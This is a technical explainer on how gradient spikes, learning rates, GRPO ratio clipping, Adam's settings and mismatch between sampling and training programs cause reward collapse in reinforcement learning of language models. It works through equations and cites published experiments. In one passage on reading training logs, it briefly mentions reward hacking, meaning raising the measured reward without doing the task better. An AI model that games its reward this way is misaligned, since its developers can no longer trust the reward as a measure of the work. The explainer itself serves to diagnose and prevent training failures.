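# How gradient spikes, learning rates and optimizer settings cause reward collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

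## From a reward to a change in the weights

In reinforcement learning, the training software gives a language model a prompt, samples several responses and scores each one with a number called the reward. It then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers apply this stage of training to models that can already write fluently, mostly to improve their mathematics, programming and use of tools such as search engines.

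A reinforcement learning run can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains within a few. Reward collapse is a sharp, lasting fall in the average training reward after a period of improvement. Accuracy on held-out problems (problems kept out of training) usually falls too. Faulty software, a badly designed reward and problems with the optimizer can all cause reward collapse. The optimizer is the procedure that turns each batch of scored responses into changes to the weights. It has a few settings, and each acts at a specific point in the training step.

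### Sampling, scoring and comparing

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the software samples a group of responses from the current model, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scorer then gives each response a reward, and the scored responses are called rollouts. For math problems, the scorer is often a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

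A raw score is a poor guide by itself, because an easy prompt earns high rewards whatever the model does. What matters is the advantage: how much better or worse a response scored than some baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If the rewards in a group of $G$ responses have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$, the advantage of response $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

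$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Suppose that two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if a response reasons correctly until a mistake at the end, the tokens in its correct steps also get −0.58.

The policy gradient converts these comparisons into a direction for the weights ("policy" is the field's word for the model in its role of choosing what to do). Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, write it as

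$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points in the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest. The factor in front, reward minus baseline, scales this gradient, so the update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. GRPO uses its normalised advantage as this factor.

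### The GRPO objective and ratio clipping

Sampling is expensive, so developers often make several updates on one batch of rollouts. After the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio measures the difference for each token $o_{i,t}$ of response $i$ to question $q$:

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the first of these updates, and both probabilities depend on the question and on the response's earlier tokens, $o_{i,<t}$.

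GRPO then maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{clip}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}})\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ. Wolfe points out in *GRPO++* that developers of reasoning models often omit the penalty.

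At the first update on a batch, every ratio equals 1, and the gradient of the main term equals the policy gradient. The term itself is zero, because the advantages in a group average to zero. The "policy loss" in a training log can therefore stay near zero while the model is learning fast, unlike the loss in ordinary training.

Ratio clipping is the limit inside the objective. Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}=0.2$ and a token's probability has risen from 0.10 at sampling to 0.13 now, a ratio of 1.3. If the response was correct, with an advantage of 1.73, the minimum is the clipped value, 1.2 × 1.73, which is constant, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the response was wrong, with an advantage of −0.58, the minimum is the unclipped value, 1.3 × (−0.58), and the token keeps its full effect. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight reasoning model,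 gives the general rule that a token drops out of the gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}$, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}$. All other tokens stay in the gradient, including a token in a wrong response whose ratio has grown to 100. That token has a hundred times its normal weight, which is one source of large gradients.

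How often clipping takes effect depends on how many updates the developers make on each batch. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that with a single update per batch, the ratios stay at 1 and clipping never activates. *DeepSeekMath* used a single update per batch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes eight optimizer steps on each batch of 4,096 responses, so the ratios have already moved from 1 at the start of seven of the eight steps.

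### Gradient norm, gradient clipping and Adam

The software now differentiates the objective (with its sign flipped, because optimizers minimise) and obtains the gradient $g$, which has one entry for every weight. Logs reduce this enormous vector to its length, the gradient norm:

$$\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_n^2}$$

A gradient spike is a training step whose gradient norm, before any clipping, is many times the run's recent typical value. A norm of 2 is therefore a spike in a run where the norm is usually 0.1, but not in one where it is usually 1.5.

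Gradient clipping acts on this vector. If the norm exceeds a set limit, the software scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and a norm of 2, it multiplies every entry by 0.05, which leaves the direction unchanged. Ratio clipping, despite the similar name, works on individual tokens before the gradient is computed, and it changes the gradient's direction because it removes some tokens' contributions. Many runs use both. *INTELLECT-2* lists a ratio limit of 0.2, an extra ceiling of 4 on the ratios of tokens in bad responses, and a gradient-norm limit of 0.1.

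After clipping, the gradient reaches the optimizer. Nearly always this is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). For each weight separately, Adam keeps two running averages:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

The first moment $m$ averages recent gradients, and the second moment $v$ averages their squares. With the default $\beta_1=0.9$ the first average reaches back about 10 steps. With $\beta_2=0.999$ the second reaches back about 1,000. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so after $t$ updates Adam divides the first by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^t$. It then uses the corrected averages, $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, to move the weight:

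$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$. Epsilon, $10^{-8}$ by default, prevents division by zero and is not the epsilon used in ratio clipping. Kingma and Ba suggested a learning rate of 0.001 for the problems they tested. Reinforcement learning of language models uses much lower rates, such as $10^{-6}$ in *DeepSeekMath* and $3\times10^{-7}$ in *INTELLECT-2*.

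The first step shows what the bias correction does. At $t=1$, the raw averages are $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ has magnitude 3.16. The correction changes the averages to $g$ and $g^2$, which reduces the magnitude to 1. Every weight then moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, based on a single batch.

### Ten times the gradient, the same step

Multiplying all gradients, past and present, by a positive constant $c$ multiplies Adam's first moment by $c$ and its second moment by $c^2$. The update divides the first moment by the square root of the second, so $c$ cancels. Kingma and Ba pointed this out for epsilon equal to zero, and it remains nearly true whenever epsilon is much smaller than $\sqrt{\hat v}$.

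Numbers make the consequence clearer. Take one weight late in training, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the default constants. Its gradients have had a typical size of $10^{-4}$ with changing signs, so its first moment has averaged out to about zero and its second moment is $10^{-8}$. That the signs cancel is a simplification, but not a wild one. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the direction of Adam's first moment with that of the next gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They got −0.007 in reinforcement learning, against 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Now a new gradient arrives:

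| Gradients | Adam's step | Relative to an ordinary step | Same ratio under plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gradient of ordinary size | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| All gradients, past and new, 10 times larger | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10 |
| Only the new gradient 10 times larger | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 | 10 |
| Only the new gradient 100 times larger | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 100 |

In the second row, the logged gradient norm would be ten times higher throughout the run, but the weight updates would barely change. Two runs with very different norms may therefore be equally safe. In the third row, the same tenfold increase occurs in a single step and makes that step's update almost ten times larger, because the second moment has barely increased. The effect of a spike depends on its size relative to the earlier gradients in Adam's running averages.

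Adam also limits how far a weight can move in one step. For the default constants, Kingma and Ba derive a maximum of $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\approx3.2$ learning rates, which a weight reaches only if all its earlier gradients were zero. They compare the learning rate to a trust region, a region around the current weights where the latest gradient can be trusted. Even a spike of a million times the usual size cannot move a weight more than 3.2 learning rates in that step, though the first moment carries part of its effect into the following steps. The danger is that one unusual batch may move very many weights that far at once. Doubling the learning rate doubles every entry in the Adam column, which no rescaling of the reward or the loss can do.

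Plain gradient descent doesn't do this division, so its step size depends directly on the size of the gradients, which are tiny here. Mukherjee and colleagues had to use a much larger learning rate for it than for AdamW, and it then matched AdamW in most of their comparisons.

The cancellation fails when the gradients are not much larger than epsilon. Most of the gradients that the MiniMax team measured were below $10^{-14}$, a million times smaller than the default epsilon.

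### What a collapse looks like in the logs

The training reward is the first curve to check, together with held-out accuracy, because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed runs, mentions a run in which this happened for 1,302 steps. That is more likely reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better) than a collapse. A run that breaks immediately is not a collapse either, because it has no improvement to lose. Verma describes a mistaken ratio limit that produced a gradient norm of about a million on the first step.

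A rising gradient norm can give some warning of collapse. Before its large runs failed, *INTELLECT-2* recorded a slow, persistent rise in the norm even without spikes, and the rise was steeper in larger models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports a similar rise in runs on the Qwen3 base models, whose validation accuracy dropped around step 300. One would expect the norm to fall during training, since a model that fits its data better has less left to correct.

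But the gradient norm can also stay steady after training has started to go wrong. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a model learning to answer questions with a search tool. Between steps 60 and 120, the reward was rising and the gradient norm was steady, but the probability the model gave to correct responses was already declining. After about step 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. A closer look showed that the reward had begun to deteriorate before the explosion, so an engineer watching only for a gradient spike would have noticed the problem late.

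Entropy is the logged measure of how widely the model spreads its bets on the next token:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens $v$, and the logged value is the average over the positions in the rollouts. A model that puts all its probability on one token has entropy 0. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and among ten, 2.3. When entropy is very low, the samples are nearly identical and the model stops exploring. Wolfe remarks that very high entropy may mean gibberish. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) raised and lowered entropy by changing the ratio limits and found worse mathematical reasoning at both extremes.

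Practitioners disagree about whether entropy should rise or fall in between. Lambert lists a slow decrease as healthy, while Wolfe quotes the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, who found that a slow increase helped. In every trial run for *INTELLECT-2*, entropy fell, then began rising after roughly 150 steps, and the run collapsed soon after. A slow rise is therefore weak evidence of trouble by itself, but a rise that follows a long decline and coincides with a growing gradient norm deserves more attention.

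Response length is just as ambiguous. Reasoning models usually write more as they improve, so longer responses may be a good sign, but the MiniMax team saw the later parts of long responses turn into garbled text as they extended the length limit. In other failed runs, responses suddenly become very short.

None of these curves identifies a cause. *INTELLECT-2* shows a small model trained once with torch.compile, a tool that rewrites the model's code to run faster, and once without it. The run with torch.compile became unstable and its reward collapsed, while the other stayed stable for 1,200 steps. The suspected cause was a single faulty piece of generated code, which no change to the learning rate would have fixed.

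### When the gradient vanishes instead

A run can also stop learning without an explosion. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The prompt then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If this happens across most of the batch, the gradient norm falls towards zero and the reward flattens. Verma treats this stall separately, as "advantage collapse". *INTELLECT-2* avoided it by sampling more responses until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages.

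The term "reward collapse" has no settled meaning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses it for a sudden drop in both response length and accuracy. It attributes this drop, under reward schemes that penalise long answers, to groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

The two failures can also occur in sequence. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a run in which the policy loss jumped to −0.37 at step 20, 5.7 times the worst value of the preceding training round, as one oversized update moved the model far from its reference. From step 21 to step 70 the policy loss was exactly zero, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 before the crash to about 0.003. All four responses to each prompt had become nearly identical, so no advantages remained. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference still affected the updates, and it slowly pulled the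 model back without teaching it anything about the task. Someone who checked only the gradient norm at step 50 would have seen a value fifty times smaller than before the crash, and no spike.

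## Where large gradients come from

The gradient of a batch is a weighted sum over its tokens. Leaving aside the averaging and the penalty for drift, GRPO computes

$$g=\sum_{i,t}w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),\qquad w_{i,t}=r_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t}$$

where the weight $w_{i,t}$ drops to zero for any token that ratio clipping removes. A spike needs either a few tokens with very large terms or a great many tokens whose terms point the same way.

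The gradient of the log-probability is bounded at the model's output. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If the sampled token has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that increase. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and approaches its limit of 1 for very unlikely tokens. By contrast, the ratio inside the weight can reach the hundreds.

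### Ratios that escape clipping

Suppose the model samples a token with probability 0.0001 in a response with an advantage of −1. If the token's probability rises to 0.01 after a few updates, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 100. The unclipped term is then 100 × (−1) = −100, and with a ratio limit of 0.2, the clipped term is 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. GRPO uses the smaller term, so the token has a weight of −100 in the gradient instead of the usual −1.

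One such token can matter even in a large batch. If 10,000 tokens have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, the gradients mostly cancel, and their sum is about 100 times as long as a single one. The token with weight −100 then contributes about as much as the other 10,000 together.

The push is in the right direction, since the token appeared in a bad response and has become more likely. PPO leaves this side unclipped on purpose, to let training move quickly away from bad responses. But *INTELLECT-2* describes spikes in the loss and the gradient norm that led to collapse, particularly in larger models, and names this gap in the clipping as a major cause. Its remedy is a second limit, $\delta$, on the ratio:

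$$\min\Big(\min(r_{i,t},\delta)\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{clip}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}})\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

With $\delta=4$, the first term in the example becomes 4 × (−1) = −4, which is still smaller than −1.2, so the objective keeps −4. If a small change in the model's weights moves the ratio from 100 to 100.1, the term stays at −4, so its derivative is zero and the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

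| Advantage | Ratio | Weight with standard clipping | Weight with the extra bound of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The bound has to be higher than $1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}$, or it would also block moderate moves away from bad responses. Its drawback is that the tokens whose probability has grown most in bad responses get no downward push from the current batch. This drawback is probably small, because ratios start again from 1 with the next batch, so the token gets an ordinary push if the model samples it again. The bound also affects only fairly unlikely tokens. Since a probability can't exceed 1, only tokens sampled with a probability below 0.25 can pass a ratio of 4.

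Another option is to cap the weight and keep the token. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) treat the ratio as a constant when computing the gradient and cap it at 5, so the token in the example would have a weight of −5. They still drop the tokens that standard clipping drops, and they criticise CISPO, the objective used for MiniMax-M1, for keeping every token.

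When a token in a bad response becomes a hundred times more likely, the increase must come from updates on other responses, because nothing in the bad response pushes the token's probability up. In *INTELLECT-2*, the trainer computes the denominator of the ratio with the weights at the start of the training step, even though older weights produced the samples. A ratio of 100 therefore means that the token's probability rose a hundredfold within at most seven updates, which is a sign that the model is changing quickly. The share of clipped tokens also rose together with the gradient norm in the two 32-billion-parameter models, while smaller models stayed stable.

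### When the sampling and training software disagree

Training–inference mismatch can affect even a run that makes only one update per batch, where large ratios from repeated updates can't explain a collapse. Most systems load the same weights into two programs, an inference engine such as vLLM, which is fast at sampling, and a training engine such as FSDP, which computes gradients. The two should give each token the same probability, but they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order can even depend on how many responses a program processes at once.

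Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence, using the same Qwen3-8B weights. The log-probabilities were nearly equal at most positions, but at one position the sampling program chose the word "that" while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon followed by a line break. In runs with a smaller model, the average log-probability gap was small, but the largest gap in a batch could come near 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

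The mismatch between sampling and training is larger in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a rounding difference can change which experts a token goes to. Low-precision number formats also increase the mismatch. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that it grew with model size when sampling used an 8-bit format and training used a 16-bit one. Using 8-bit numbers for both removed the part of the mismatch caused by this difference in precision.

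The mismatch can distort the gradient because the policy gradient relies on a cancellation. If the model samples tokens with its own probabilities $p(v)$, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero:

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla\log p(v)=\nabla\sum_v p(v)=0$$

Only differences in reward then move the model in a consistent direction. If another program samples with slightly different probabilities $q(v)$, the average is no longer zero. For example, if the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the training program gives it 0.01, the token appears forty times as often as it would if the training program did the sampling. Each time it appears, the derivative of its log-probability is close to the maximum. The update may then contain a drift unrelated to which responses were better.

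Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, suspected this mismatch after four failed GRPO runs. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. Some runs made one update on all 1,024 responses, and others made four updates on 256 each. In all four runs, the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed, and the standard fixes didn't help. Because the single-update runs also failed, the team looked for a fault in the underlying software. The four failures justify the suspicion but don't prove the cause. The team has since revised the essay, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

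#### A single bad token

*LongCat-Next* (2026), the technical report on a text, image and audio model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that one or a few tokens often set off a collapse during reinforcement learning on image understanding. The sampling program had given such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same response, the two programs' probabilities differed by only around 0.001 on average.

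A token like this is noise that the model would rarely produce if the computation were exact. The model has to continue from it, which makes the rest of the response unreliable. If training then raises the probability of some of these noisy tokens, the next batch contains more of them. Entropy and mismatch rise together, and long responses are affected most because they have more positions where this can happen.

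The team counted how many responses in each batch had at least one token with a gap above 0.4. This count rose with entropy, gradient norm and the overall mismatch, and the reward eventually fell. This correlation doesn't show which of them drove the others.

#### Removing the correction from a 30-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested the mismatch more directly. They started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, and trained it on 4,096 math problems with a reward of 1 or 0. To make the mismatch large, they sampled in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

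Their starting point is that the full ratio between the current model and the program that produced the sample is a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{updates since sampling}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from the sampling program, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from the training program under the same old weights. If the training program computes both probabilities in the right-hand factor, ordinary GRPO contains only that factor. An importance-sampling correction also multiplies the token's gradient by the left-hand factor.

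With one update per batch, the corrected version was the most stable and reached the best accuracy. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly and entropy fell sharply. Adding routing replay, which makes the training program reuse the experts chosen during sampling, reduced the measured mismatch, but the uncorrected run with replay still collapsed in this deliberately hard setting.

Runs with two, four or eight updates per batch needed both ratio clipping and routing replay, and collapsed early without either one. With two updates, replaying the experts that the training program had chosen under the old weights worked better than replaying the sampling program's choices. With four or eight, training stayed stable only when replaying the sampling program's choices.

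Entropy fell in the uncorrected Qwen run but rose sharply in the LongCat-Next run, so entropy alone isn't enough to detect a mismatch. The Qwen experiments are good evidence that an uncorrected mismatch can cause collapse. They tracked entropy and the mismatch but not the gradient norm, so they don't show whether a gradient spike is part of the process.

#### When the correction is the problem

The correction can itself create large gradients. For the LongCat-Next token, the factor is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, which makes the token's contribution forty times smaller. If the two probabilities were swapped, the factor would be 40, and the contribution would be forty times larger. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these factors in a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that factors above 1 accounted for 99.96% of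 the variance. With the exact correction, their upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate was more than twenty times the corresponding figure without correction.

Most methods therefore cap the factor, which is called truncated importance sampling. Yu and colleagues argue that one cap for all tokens is too crude. If $p$ is the training program's probability for a token, the factor $k$ is

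$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{d}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two programs in log-odds. Suppose $e^{d}=3$. A token at $p=0.1$ gets a factor of 2.8, but a token at $p=0.99$ gets only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the first and leave the second alone, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their own method sets the cap at $1+2.3(1-p)$, apart from a small adjustment for tokens very close to certainty. This gives 3.07 for the first token and 1.02 for the second.

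They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with three random seeds per method. The results for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B show how much the form of the correction matters:

| Correction | Average accuracy on five math benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 28.9 |
| No correction | 31.0 |
| Exact correction | 32.5 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 |
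| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.9 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8 |
| The same cap, plus a lower limit that raises small factors | 6.0 |

The uncorrected runs ended slightly above the starting model, so mismatch doesn't always destroy a run. The worst results came from badly chosen corrections, especially those that raised small factors to a lower limit. These factors belong to tokens that the sampling program produced more often than the training program would have, as in LongCat-Next, and raising the factors restores part of those tokens' influence.

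Correcting token by token also does nothing about the damage that follows a bad token. *LongCat-Next* reports that truncated importance sampling and a related correction each delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps. This is probably because the correction reduces the weight of the bad token, while the garbled text after it has ordinary factors and keeps its full weight. Averaging over the response doesn't catch the problem either, because in a response of 1,000 tokens, a factor of 0.025 at one position lowers the average log-factor by only 0.004.

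One could instead multiply the factors of all the tokens in a response. Li and Liu (2025) show that this removes the bias, but the variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ measures the disagreement per token. With $\chi^2=0.001$, this expression is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000. Without a cap, the correction is unusable for long reasoning responses.

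The LongCat-Next team ended up discarding any response in which a single token's gap exceeded a threshold, and any response whose entropy was far above the batch average. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* got the best results by both capping the factor for each token and rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch. The reward stayed close to that of a run with no mismatch. Discarding responses wastes sampling, and some of them may have been useful.

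### Responses that get stuck in a loop

During the training of MiniMax-M1, difficult prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive responses, whose large gradients could destabilize training. The developers therefore stopped generating a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Tokens in any loop become easy to predict, so this rule can also catch loops that vary slightly, which a search for repeated text would miss.

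A loop of very predictable tokens can produce a large gradient, plausibly because the tokens all push in nearly the same direction. At a probability of 0.99, each token's derivative at the output is only 0.01, but 3,000 of them pushing the same way add up to 30. Suppose an ordinary response of 3,000 tokens has 600 uncertain ones, with a probability of 0.5 each. If their gradients point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 0.5 × √600 ≈ 12. At 30,000 tokens, with the same share uncertain, the loop's total is 300 and the ordinary response's is about 39.

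The way the objective averages over tokens also affects how much weight a long response gets. The original GRPO divides each response's sum by its length, so a long loop has no more total weight than a short answer. MiniMax's objective, as Zheng and colleagues write it, divides by the number of tokens in the whole group instead, so a response ten times as long gets ten times the weight. Stopping the loop early limits its length and its gradient, and saves sampling time.

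### Rewards that flip between zero and one

With a pass-or-fail reward, a change in one response can determine whether a whole group contributes to the policy gradient. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero. If one becomes correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the other seven fall to −0.38 each. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages add up to 8 in any group of eight with both correct and wrong responses, however many are correct.

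The gradient norm can jump just because the number of mixed groups changes between batches. Suppose that 2 of the 64 groups in one batch are mixed, and 18 in the next. If the groups' gradients are unrelated, the norm rises by a factor of √9 = 3. Such jumps are most likely late in training, when the model solves most prompts every time and only a few mixed groups remain. They are also limited in size, so a hundredfold spike needs another explanation. The largest possible advantage in a group of $G$ responses is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for 8 responses and 7.9 for 64.

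*ReDit* (2025), a paper on pass-or-fail rewards, plots the gradient norm during GRPO training and finds both vanishing gradients and spikes. Its method adds a little random noise to each reward, which makes the curves smoother. But the noise itself can explain the smoothness. When all the responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the noise, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny noise into advantages of normal size. The group then contributes a steady gradient with no information about which response was better. The paper also reports faster learning, which is better evidence for the method than the smoother curves.

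### Whether the spike comes first

A gradient spike during a collapse may be a cause or an effect of it. The most informative test so far is an intervention in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program that computes the same probabilities as the training program because it shares that program's model code and fixes the order of every sum. The same models were then trained with VeXact and with vLLM.

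The first comparison trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no ratio clipping. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Only the sampling program differed, so the mismatch caused this collapse. In the vLLM run, the loss and gradient norm became erratic along with the reward. VeXact removed both the mismatch and the spikes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mismatch caused the collapse through the spikes.

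The order of events is clearer in the GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, which made four updates per batch. In some runs, the training program recomputed the denominator of the ratio, and in others it used the sampling program's value. With VeXact, where the two values are the same, the reward stayed around 0.93.

When the training program recomputed the denominator, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by about step 1,665. The large spike in the gradient norm became visible only after the first decline, so it can't have caused that decline, though it may have contributed to the final one. A standard measure of how far the model had moved from its old version stayed nearly flat during the first 700 steps, so it didn't reveal the first decline either.

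With the sampling program's value, the reward fell to roughly 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss. In a separate short run on GSM8K, 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the wrong direction over the first ten steps, for instance becoming less likely after a good response, while no tokens did so with VeXact. Mismatch can evidently misdirect updates for a long time while the gradient stays at an ordinary size. Runs with other random seeds and with a small Llama model gave similar results, although all of these experiments were on mathematics.

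The spikes most likely to do harm themselves are those caused by very large ratios. When a ratio reaches 100, the policy has already shifted, but the oversized term can then dominate the next update. The extra bound removes that term and leaves the rest of the batch unchanged, and *INTELLECT-2* reports that training became much more stable. It doesn't show matched runs with and without the bound, so this evidence is weaker than the VeXact comparison. Very tight gradient clipping delayed the remaining collapses but didn't prevent them, which suggests that large gradients were only part of the problem.

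With repetitive loops, the text has already degenerated before the trainer computes a gradient, so the spike begins as a symptom. The spike may still make things worse, but the 3,000-token rule removes the long text together with its gradient, so it can't separate their effects. With pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient may jump only because more prompts in the batch had mixed results, without any damage or shift in the policy.

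The optimizer may also cause some of the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* finds that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space and that smaller updates suppress it, so lowering the learning rate is a possible remedy. A learning rate that is too high could therefore move the model to a region where the two programs disagree more, long before the gradient norm spikes.

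## Choosing the size of the learning rate

If the learning rate is too high, a run can learn quickly at first and then lose ground. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this with a small sweep, a set of runs that differ in only one setting. The sweep trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
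| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.454 at step 80, still rising |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 at step 80 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.478 at step 30, then down to 0.372 at step 80 |

The highest learning rate was ahead of the lowest at step 30 but well behind it by step 80, so a sweep that stopped at step 30 would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

### The one-step bound

The gradient gives the slope of the expected reward $J$ at the current weights. The further the weights move, the less that slope can be trusted, because the reward surface curves. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance $d$ never changes the gradient by more than $Ld$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and estimated gradient $\hat g$ then satisfies

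$$J(\theta+\eta\hat g)\ \ge\ J(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla J\cdot\hat g-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$$

The estimate comes from one batch, so it equals the true gradient plus noise. Let $S$ be the squared length of the true gradient and $V$ the variance of the noise. If the noise averages to zero, then $\nabla J\cdot\hat g$ averages to $S$ and $\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$ averages to $S+V$, which gives

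$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in }J]\ \ge\ \eta S-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}(S+V)$$

The gain grows with the learning rate and the penalty with its square. *Beyond Precision* uses this difference to argue that a lower rate reduces the harm from noise faster than it slows learning. The right-hand side is positive only if

$$\eta<\frac{2S}{L(S+V)}$$

Suppose $L=1$ and $V=9$. Early in training, when $S=1$, the limit is 2/10 = 0.2. Later, when the model has less left to learn and $S$ has fallen to 0.1, the limit is 0.2/9.1, or about 0.022. A learning rate of 0.1 guarantees an average gain of 0.05 per step at first, but later the same formula gives −0.036, so that rate no longer guarantees progress.

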